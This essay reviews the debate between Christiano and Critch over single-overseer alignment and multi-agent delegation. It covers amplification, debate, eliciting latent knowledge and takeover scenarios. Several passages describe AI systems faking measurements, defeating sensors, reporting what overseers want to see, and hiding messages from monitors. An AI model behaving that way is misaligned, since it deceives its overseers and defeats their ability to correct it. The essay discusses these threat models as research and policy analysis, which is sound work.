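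Individual respondents differed widely from those averages. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, and 64 per cent of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). The scenarios also overlap, and *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) advises readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Still, Christiano's two stories together got about twice the probability of the single superintelligence, and 69 per cent of respondents had become less worried about the superintelligence since entering the field. Christiano and his colleagues nevertheless kept their technical work to one overseer training one system.

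The survey's descriptions of the stories partly explain this focus. They attributed the failures in both Part I and Part II to what training produces, so someone who found the stories likely could consistently keep studying how to train one system better. The survey option closest to structural risk was a war between humans that AI had made worse.

Clarke and another researcher, Martin, treated the stories in much the same way when they compared seven takeover scenarios later in 2021. They defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, so every story on their list involves misaligned systems. They sorted the stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. They also listed whether the systems cooperate or fight, but left the effects for a later post.

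Clarke and Martin arranged the slower stories with many systems by how badly the training goes wrong. In Part I, training rewards systems for making the world look good on a large and detailed set of measurements. These are so hard to fake that there is perhaps an even chance that the systems leave some people alone. The measurements in Christiano's 2021 story are easier to fake. In the Production Web, training rewards output regardless of human approval, so extinction is the only likely result. In Part II, the systems' goals are unrelated to the training objective.

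Critch had put much of the blame for the Production Web on competition. Clarke and Martin treated competition as a secondary cause, and thought that failures involving the worst-trained systems would require the most of it. Such systems would cause obvious accidents early on, so only very strong competition could explain why people kept deploying them.

### An overseer made of many machines

The one overseer in Christiano's research could include many machines as well as a person. He explained his main proposal, iterated amplification, in a 2018 interview. Training starts with a weak AI system whose work a person can judge unaided. As the system becomes about as capable as a person, the overseer starts using several copies of it as assistants. To judge a difficult piece of work, the person splits the question into easier ones, gives these to the copies and combines their answers. The person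 and the copies together judge better than the person alone, and their judgements train the next version of the system. Copies of that version then become the assistants, and the cycle repeats.

Some invented figures illustrate how this might keep the overseer ahead. Suppose the first version can do whatever a person can do in an hour, and the overseer always has ten copies of the latest version as assistants. Each judgement then draws on 11 hours of work, one from the person and ten from the copies. If the next version learns to match that judgement by itself, the person and ten copies of it can do 111 hours of work, and one round later they can do 1,111. The person still puts in only an hour each time, so by the end the human part is minimal, as Christiano said.

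For this to work, a system trained by a smarter overseer must end up trying to do what that overseer wants, and a group made up of a person and aligned copies must itself be aligned. Mistakes can also accumulate. If a judgement depends on 111 hour-long pieces of work, each with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that would ruin the judgement, it will be sound only about a third of the time. The copies therefore have to check each other, which will help less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

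In debate, which Christiano proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in 2018, two copies of an AI system give different answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's case. A person decides which copy was more truthful and useful, and training rewards the winner. For example, one copy might claim that a factory design is safe while the other claims it will leak. The person can't check the whole design, but the second copy can narrow the argument down to a single valve, which the person can check. Honesty is the best strategy if lies are harder to defend than to expose, but not if the dishonest copy can always retreat to a point that the judge can't follow. The inspectors in Christiano's 2021 story become useless in roughly this way.

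So these methods already involve many AI systems, possibly thousands. They are still what Critch calls single-single delegation because only one person or group is delegating, and everything the copies do is supposed to serve that person or group. In multi-multi delegation, many people or groups with different aims delegate to many systems.

### Amplification in the police department

With amplification, the reward for the policing system in Part I would come from an overseer, perhaps the police chief, who examines a plan before the city adopts it. The reward would no longer depend on complaints or on how safe residents say they feel.

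Suppose the system proposes a longer form for reporting burglaries. The chief asks one assistant how many burglaries the form would prevent and another how many victims would give up before finishing it. A third looks at insurance claims in cities with longer forms. They answer that the form would prevent no burglaries and reduce reports by a fifth. The chief rejects the plan, and the system learns that it gets no reward for lowering the figures if the burglaries continue.

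The city in Part I also has an automated auditor, but chooses it by its results. Amplification is supposed to build the auditor step by step from the chief's own reasoning, so that nobody has to trust it just because the figures look good.

However, it works best for plans that somebody can explain. If another system finds by trial and error that an odd pattern of patrols prevents crime, and nobody can say why, the chief has to approve the pattern blindly or do without it, even though the next city may well approve it.

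Amplification also doesn't change the chief's aims. A plan that drives burglars into the next town could pass every check if the chief cares only about this one. The next town's chief could then adopt the same plan, and both would spend money pushing the same burglars back and forth, even though each system did exactly what its chief wanted.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) simplified the ending of the 2021 story to one scene, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor works out what a camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. The system searches for actions that lead to a video people will like, then carries them out. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief and another might let the thief swap the diamond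 for a fake, yet the two videos could look the same.

In the 2021 story, society responds to such problems by installing more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to use many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently complex plan might defeat them all. They also thought it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard.

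They proposed asking the system instead. The predictor must in some sense know about any tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Developers could train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using what the predictor has worked out. If the reporter said the diamond would be gone, developers could reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. An honest reporter would therefore help with the inspectors whose evidence nobody can follow.

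Training the reporter to be honest is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would both do well in those situations. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Suppose people label 1,000 easy cases and get ten of them wrong. The human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. Training would then favour the human simulator, which reports that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe. If people made no mistakes, both reporters would score 1,000, and it isn't obvious which one training would find.

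Christiano and colleagues looked for such problems with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a plausible, but not necessarily likely, situation in which it would fail. In their main example, the predictor and the people both reason using a Bayes net, a network of facts with probabilities for how each depends on others. They knew that a real system would be messier, but thought this would probably make honesty harder to train, and that simple cases would let them work faster. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses the same diamond and cameras.

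This way of working is a practical reason to study one overseer. A training method that can't protect one diamond in a vault is unlikely to protect an economy, and its flaws are much easier to find in the vault example. The vault's owner could avoid the problem by refusing to use an AI system that chooses incomprehensible plans, but Christiano and colleagues worried that such systems might work so well that somebody would have strong incentives to build them anyway. Competition therefore explains why people can't just avoid the problem, but it isn't part of the problem the researchers set out to solve.

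### What Christiano had said by 2019

Christiano gave his reasons for this focus over several years, and gave some of them only after Critch had challenged him.

The earliest reason is that he saw the different kinds of delegation as one problem. In the 2018 interview, he described the alignment problem in the same way whether people wanted AI to help them govern, enforce the law or run a company. If these are all the same problem, policing and management don't need separate theories.

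Christiano had also traced the catastrophes in *What failure looks like* to a failure to solve intent alignment, whether AI had spread through society or was still in one laboratory. A researcher who doesn't know how fast AI will improve has good reason to work on a fault that matters in both cases. This argument depends on the claim that the fault is the same in both. It also doesn't cover harms that don't come from a fault in training, like the one to the two towns.

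Christiano did take competition seriously. In the interview he called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem. If everybody's property were perfectly secure, cautious people could develop AI slowly on their own land. In reality, whoever goes faster gets a larger share of the world's resources. He then qualified this by noting that people also want nicer things next year. He guessed that without competition the problem might be about a third as large.

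He thought people could either agree to build only safe AI or find ways to make safe AI as effective as the alternatives. He worked on the second approach, so he required any solution to be competitive. He didn't expect the first developers of very capable AI to have much time to be careful, because AI systems that were almost as good would already be everywhere. A method that made a system safe but much slower would be of little use to them.

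He also compared how much each factor mattered with how easy it was to change. He thought the difficulty of the technical problem would affect the outcome most, followed by people's behaviour, including their investment in safety and whether they could reach agreements. He thought research done in advance mattered less than behaviour, but increasing it by 10 per cent would be incredibly cheap, whereas an equally large change in behaviour would be an "epic project".

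This is probably the best reason for focusing on one overseer, and it holds even if coordination is important. It concerns what the next researcher should do, so it becomes weaker as more researchers follow it and the easy technical work runs out.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even a perfect method of training one system might not help much if other people's systems were misaligned and more ruthless. Christiano addressed this problem later in 2019, using strategy stealing, an idea from game theory.

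In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts you. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow it as if playing second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The proof works even if nobody knows what the strategy would be.

Christiano made a similar argument about influence over the future. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control 99 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy the AI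 in this way and end up with influence they can use for whatever they later decide they want.

If this is right, a solution for one overseer would solve much of the problem for a world of many systems. People would need most of the resources and aligned systems about as capable as the bad ones, but they wouldn't need to correct every bad system. The result is only an average, though, so it could mean that people are certain to keep 99 per cent of the world or that they have a one in 100 chance of losing all of it.

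The argument also shows why Christiano wanted safety to slow growth so little. Suppose the people's groups are more careful than the unaligned AI and so grow more slowly. The table uses invented growth rates to show how much of the world the unaligned AI would own if it started with 1 per cent and its holdings grew 10,000-fold.

| Growth rate of people's groups, relative to the unaligned AI | Unaligned AI's final share |
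|---|---|
| The same | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

People can afford a small handicap, but with a large one they lose half the world to a competitor that began with almost nothing.

Christiano listed 11 ways the assumption could fail. The most salient to him was a failure to solve alignment. People can't copy a strategy that requires superhuman planning if their superhuman planners won't work for them. Another was that people are easier to kill than software, so an unaligned AI could threaten them with a lethal disease and they couldn't make the same threat in return.

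A reader thought that many of the failures on the list came from a single conflict. An obedient AI system has to respect what its user wants in the short term, whereas an unaligned one can do whatever best serves its long-term goal. If the unaligned system's best plan takes fifty years and involves thousands of shell companies, an obedient system might suggest the same plan, but its user could well refuse because it is too complicated to understand. An aligned system also has no long-term goal of its own to plan for. Christiano replied that this was what the assumption was about. Under the assumption, a good plan for a particular long-term goal can become a plan for gaining more flexible influence. He hadn't shown that this was true, and was interested in how it might turn out to be false.

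Even if people could copy every strategy, copying would protect only their share of the future, which could still be destroyed for everyone. In Critch's Flash War, each country answers the other's threat of annihilation with the same threat, and neither falls behind until both are destroyed. The strategy-stealing argument is therefore a good answer to the worry that a few misaligned systems will outcompete aligned ones, but it is much less informative about what happens when aligned systems serve people in conflict with each other.

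### The defence in 2021

When Critch called for more research on bargaining and on interactions among many systems, Christiano and others had to defend the older focus. Christiano's savings calculation was meant to show that people could keep their values at very little cost. The main exception was the cost of aligning each system with its user. He thought working on this problem, known as single-single alignment, was the easiest way to reduce that cost, and he was sceptical of most of the kinds of coordination research that Critch recommended.

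Vanessa Kosoy suggested asking aligned systems to work out how to cooperate, which might let people leave the rest to AI. She also thought that uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves, even if they saw only a small chance that others would do the same. That is reasonable if a system can tell which others have changed, because it risks little by changing when it can cooperate with those and stay on guard against the rest. Kosoy said only that the idea seemed plausible and needed more research.

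She was less optimistic than Christiano that aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI. She suspected that making a system safe would always reduce its capability at least slightly, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start. If she is right, somebody has to arrange that head start, probably by getting companies or governments to hold back unaligned systems. This would require a lot of coordination before capable aligned systems exist to help with it.

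Carl Shulman also thought that smart aligned systems could do the technical research on cooperation. He added that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the humans developing AI. This is a reasonable objection to some of the research Critch favoured, but a weak argument for concentrating on one overseer, because people can't leave a problem to aligned AI if they have to solve it before aligned AI exists. Another commenter pointed out that leaders might be able to tell whether their AI was competent to handle a conflict only because researchers had already studied cooperation and developed tests for that competence.

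In December 2021 Christiano explained more fully to Filan how the individual problem becomes a social one. He compared a misaligned AI system to a bad employee and asked Filan to imagine ten of them for every human. If people became unhappy with the AI systems' work, they might have no other way to get things done as efficiently, and the systems could stop them from taking the work back. He expected such systems to run most of the important armies by default.

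Christiano also divided the dangers by when they would arrive. He expected change to become so fast that a nuclear war that might otherwise be hundreds of years away could happen within a couple of years. People would experience this as a disaster caused by AI, but for the AI systems it would come after many generations of change. In the same sense, one could call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought such problems belonged, in some sense, to the later civilization, which AI would largely run, and that aligned systems would look after human interests as it faced them.

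But he told Filan that, besides alignment, people would have to handle other risks themselves early in the transition, before AI was competent enough to help much. Of these, he most feared that AI would change how people talk and think about what they want, and lead them to values they would once have rejected. By then they would be happy with the result, and nobody outside could make them try again. He guessed that misaligned AI made the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, and said other causes would account for most of humanity's shortfall from its potential.

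A commenter under Critch's post explained the disagreement more simply. On this reading, Christiano thinks it is basically always easier to fix the original cause of misalignment, while Critch thinks it may sometimes be more realistic to reduce competition and keep slightly misaligned systems in check through constant vigilance. Christiano's 2021 story is then a counterexample to Critch, because society tries vigilance and it works only for a while. This reading describes the story fairly, but it makes Christiano sound more confident in a technical solution than he was. In 2018 he had argued that more technical research would take few resources, and said that the difficulty of the problem was the largest uncertainty.

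## The criticism of that choice and the record since 2020

Christiano's best reason for studying one overseer was about what the next researcher should work on. Critch thought that researcher should work on something else, and he gave his reasons in 2020, before he wrote the Production Web stories, first in a long paper with David Krueger and then in a ranking of research fields.

### Four kinds of delegation

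*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats AI systems as things people delegate tasks to. It sorts cases by how many people delegate and how many systems do the work, with the number of people listed first. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Single-single | A police chief has one system plan the patrols |
| Single-multi | The chief has separate systems plan patrols, answer calls and audit the records |
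| Multi-single | Three towns share one patrol system, and each wants more officers |
| Multi-multi | Each town has its own system, and each system drives burglars into the other towns |

Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single person if its members agree well enough for a system to treat them as one, but they leave open when that is true. They also allow several systems to be viewed as one composite system. Christiano's amplification is single-single delegation if you treat the overseer's copies as one machine, and single-multi otherwise.

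Critch and Krueger found that most technical work on catastrophic risk had concerned single-single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. They understood why, since it is still hard to make one system do what one person wants. But they expected more people and more systems to become involved, which they call the multiplicity thesis. If a laboratory builds one powerful system that obeys it, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the founders may disagree about how to use it. The laboratory can also make money by selling copies, and its rivals can build similar systems.

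Christiano also expected many systems, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much to prepare. ARCHES gives an example in support of each view. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain gases damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed a treaty banning them, without any new theory of cooperation. The example in favor of more preparation is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but they think it wise to work on multi-multi delegation in technical detail before anyone needs the results. The ozone treaty came 14 years after the discovery, so it is less reassuring if Christiano was right that people might have only a year or so between the first serious trouble and a takeover.

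Critch and Krueger also describe a failure that no single team could have caused. One group deploys a system for managing machine-learning projects, which is safe only because it lacks some important ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. The system is now "prepotent", meaning that it will transform the world in a way people can't stop or reverse. Each group might have tested its own product carefully. A catastrophe would still require the combined system to be misaligned, which Critch and Krueger think is likely because nobody tried to align the combination.

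### Critch's ranking of research fields

Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) scored ten fields on how helpful work in them would be in preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each field was and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. All scores are out of ten, and he called them entirely subjective. The label "Zero" marks fields whose simplest use involves no human delegating anything.

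| Field | What it studies | Delegation | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | Zero-single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and decisions | Zero-single | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | Zero-multi | 2 | 4 | 0 |
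| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | Single-single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding harm outside the task | Single-single | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single-single | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | Single-single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Preventing unfair automated decisions | Multi-single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
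| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | Multi-single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Making companies and systems answerable | Multi-multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The ranking depends on more than whether research involves many systems. Interpretability shares the top score, although its simplest use involves one person and one system. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores only 2 because Critch expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast machines. Even research that teaches machines to cooperate could backfire if they cooperated with each other and left people out.

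Critch gave preference learning a score of 1, a harsh verdict on Christiano's line of work. Christiano was the first author of a well-known 2017 paper on training systems from human preferences. Critch argued that advertisers would always pay for this research because they need to know what people will click on. He said much the same about alignment in general, and argued that progress on it lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which gives governments less time to agree on treaties.

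Critch compared this with his experience in 2011, when he became convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, but others thought it was too soon to worry. He now expected alignment to take off and create a need for "AI civility", and alignment researchers were telling him it was too soon to worry about that.

Critch wanted computer scientists to prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning public pressure on companies to produce or avoid some effect on society. Suppose voters want automated companies to show that their deals don't harm outsiders. The companies can say this is impossible if the necessary method is ten years away, but that is harder to say if researchers have already published one. He thought this preparation was the most important thing a computer scientist could do to prevent extinction.

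Readers argued that, by Critch's own standard, some of the work he had marked down deserved more credit. Rohin Shah pointed out that most such demands will be for a system with some loosely described property, such as never tricking people into thinking it is human. To meet one, developers have to turn the description into a training signal and make sure the behaviour holds in new situations, which takes something very close to preference learning, plus the robustness research that Critch had also given a score of 1. Another commenter, Nisan, suggested that two people might need a well-aligned system before they could ask it to draft a contract between them.

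Daniel Filan objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or do little for safety. For example, established companies may capture a regulator and use it to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He thought the European Union's data protection law was valuable despite its flaws, because it established that governments could restrict how companies' systems reason about people.

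### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Critch's low score for alignment depends on his assumption that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, in which case safety research mostly changes the release date. In the comments under *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Christiano suggested that companies instead weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

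To see why this matters, suppose that a system starts at zero and gains one point each in reliability and speed every year, and that safety research would add two points of reliability at the start.

| Release rule | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 (Critch) | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 3, reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 (Christiano) | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 4, reliability 6 |

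The research leads to an earlier release under both rules, which supports part of Critch's complaint. But under Christiano's rule the system is also safer at release. Critch replied that reliability mattered so much in practice that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is some evidence for Christiano, since OpenAI released it despite its testers' doubts, partly because the model was popular in a trial.

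Christiano later pointed out that the Production Web stories also fit his rule better. Companies in them adopt less aligned systems because those systems can do more, and the shareholders eventually get nothing. Critch answered that the threshold for adopting a system would be too low. Companies would want a system reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, but they wouldn't check whether people could survive in a world full of such systems. This plausibly explains why companies might ignore harm to outsiders, but it is less convincing about harm to their own shareholders, who have an obvious interest in a higher threshold. Both men thought they were unlikely to settle the disagreement and ended the discussion.

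Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what follows from the companies' interest in alignment. Critch said he would recommend alignment research to new researchers if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, but he didn't expect them to stop. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's own story were trying and failing. If that happens, the money already going into alignment doesn't show that more help would be wasted. A company may also pay only for methods that work on its current products and neglect harder cases.

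Critch said Christiano had wrongly taken him to assume that extra work on alignment would achieve nothing. He thought a newcomer would do more good by working on conflicts between companies and countries, because those conflicts would greatly affect what each side wanted its systems to do. He also said several times that he didn't want Christiano to stop working on alignment.

### Christiano's doubts about the alternatives

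Christiano thought that people who had solved single-single alignment would already have two ways to handle situations involving many people and many AI systems. Organisations such as companies and governments could use aligned AI much as they use employees, and systems representing individuals could take part in markets and elections. He asked which of the remaining dangers technical research could reduce.

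He agreed that existing institutions might not cope, and considered improving them one of the most important things anyone could do. But he didn't think this work would look much like AI research, or that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wanted AI to improve more at tasks that help society make good decisions than at other tasks. He would not have put multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice near the top of his list. He thought reasonably aligned AI systems would have coordination problems much like people's, so he expected to learn more from studying people and their institutions.

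Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's power to act doesn't make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society from the start, by which he meant that outsiders could see how they worked and tell that they were beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what other people's systems were doing. He also thought leaving the problem to future AI was a terrible idea, because people who hadn't studied group decisions themselves couldn't tell whether its answers were sensible.

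That last point is Critch's best reply, because it applies even if the AI is honest. A government might ask a well-aligned system how to divide power fairly among its citizens and be unable to judge the honest answer it gets. But this is a stronger reason to have some experts in social choice than to give the subject priority over alignment, because an unaligned system would be a worse problem for the government than not understanding the answer.

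Vanessa Kosoy generalized the dispute by distinguishing between aligning one system with one user and aligning all systems together with society. If single-user alignment falls behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing people value. If only alignment with society falls behind, a small group may take absolute power, or several groups may go to war. Which problem to work on depends on how fast each would progress anyway, how hard each is and whether one must be solved first. She was less convinced than Critch that alignment with society should have priority, and asked for more detailed arguments on these points.

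Christiano doubted that the research Critch favoured would prevent her second outcome. If one group gains most of the power, it has little reason to use an algorithm that gives everyone a say. Kosoy answered that states might have to force companies to share control of AI, much as they now keep a monopoly on violence. Such an algorithm would help a state that wanted to do this, but someone would still have to persuade the state to do it.

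Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it was too early to say that AI would need the same institutions as people do, since experiments might show that AI systems coordinate in some harmful way that a particular new rule could prevent. He asked why one should put all one's hopes on plan A, aligning individual systems, when plan B was relatively neglected. Christiano said he wasn't recommending that, but was trying to understand how plan B could be much more important even before considering neglect.

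By the end of the 2021 discussion, the practical disagreement was fairly small. Shah still guessed that one more technical researcher would achieve more by working on intent alignment, but he thought this mattered less than which subject the person found more interesting. Critch enthusiastically agreed about the importance of interest. He said he was trying to change a situation in which almost everyone who worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation.

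### Two groups of researchers who rarely met

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two groups of people that hardly overlap. One thinks technically about extinction from AI. The other, which is large and growing, thinks technically about how groups of agents behave, such as by forming alliances or exhausting a shared resource. Critch's main example of someone in both groups was Allan Dafoe, whose paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) had co-authors at the AI company DeepMind with strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning. Critch noted that Joel Leibo, one of the best known of these co-authors, was not on DeepMind's safety team.

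One commenter thought this was unfair to safety researchers, many of whom had thought about such processes under other names. Critch's own post listed several examples, including research on companies that race each other to lower safety standards. It even listed a book about how societies get stuck with bad arrangements by Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI usually involved a single machine. Another commenter said Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had argued in 2015 that autonomous systems would take over fields such as warfare and corporate management, because anyone who kept humans in charge would be too slow.

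Critch conceded that he should have asked for more communication between the two groups instead of implying that only one of them thought about these processes. But the examples barely weaken his narrower complaint. He was asking for people who could design AI systems that behave well during a race, and the examples are mostly essays and policy papers that explain why a race might happen.

### Whether the subject stayed neglected

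In 2021 Critch predicted that researchers concerned with extinction would continue to neglect multi-multi delegation for at least three to five years. He gave scepticism like Christiano's as a major reason. The three years ended in spring 2024 and the five in spring 2026. He didn't say how to measure neglect, and whether he was right depends a lot on the measure.

If neglect means that nobody funds the work, the forecast was wrong almost at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment to support research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI and people. In 2022 Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", helped start a research group in Prague on the alignment of complex systems, including those made up of many people and AIs.

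These were small compared with the effort on single systems. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to align systems much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team the following year, so the promise is a poor guide to what it spent. But no AI company made a promise of that size for multi-multi delegation in that period, so the forecast looks right about relative funding.

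The published research gives a similar picture until about 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues found that other surveys of AI risk focused mainly on individual systems. Some earlier work had examined failures that occur only among several agents, but it wasn't about advanced AI. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda covered conflict between powerful AI systems, though it mostly proposed research directions and didn't set out the risks. Hammond and colleagues had a reason to find a gap for their survey to fill, so their judgement is weaker evidence than a count of papers would be. But they knew the field well and were writing almost four years after the forecast.

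Their report also helped fill the gap. It divides failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it together; conflict, where they want different things and can't reach a deal; and collusion, where they cooperate when people would prefer that they didn't. Hammond and colleagues then list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. One is selection pressure, which covers much of what Critch meant when he described competition as a control loop. They found that an earlier survey had also discussed competitive pressure, but mostly among companies and states.

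*Distributional AGI Safety*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, is probably the best evidence that attention had begun to shift before the five years were over. The paper argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills, and that testing each agent separately would then miss it. It proposes letting agents trade in controlled markets, with records, reputations and outside oversight. This is close to what Critch had wanted, because technical researchers at a leading laboratory are designing the rules under which many systems interact. But the paper too begins by observing that safety research has concentrated on individual systems.

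The literature on collusion was also growing by 2026. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that are supposed to cooperate, cites research on agents that divide up markets, agents that hide messages in ordinary text, and ways to adapt human rules against collusion. Much of this work may not count against Critch's forecast. Agents that divide up a market would naturally belong to rival sellers, so that is a multi-multi problem. But agents that hide messages from their overseer could all belong to the same company.

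When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they were studying single-multi delegation, since all the agents were working for OpenAI. Better monitoring by OpenAI might have stopped the attack without any agreement between companies.

Companies have a strong reason to pay for that kind of research, because they want to run many agents at once without losing control of them. Critch expected this in 2020, when he predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would no longer be neglected at all by 2030. He thought it would help so little because companies would want fleets of machines. Counting papers with "multi-agent" in the title would therefore make his forecast look worse than it was.

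The gradual disempowerment argument of January 2025 is a clearer case against Critch, because it describes many institutions delegating to many AI systems, and others in the field soon replied to it in detail. But it offers little that an engineer could build, so it resembles the essays he had already listed in 2021.

The forecast was therefore right on every measure for the first three years, except that a funder and a few small groups did exist. By the end of the fifth year it was wrong about ideas, since researchers worried about extinction were writing and arguing about multi-multi delegation. It was still mostly right about technical work on systems with different owners, though the proposal from Google DeepMind makes that less certain than it would have been a year earlier.
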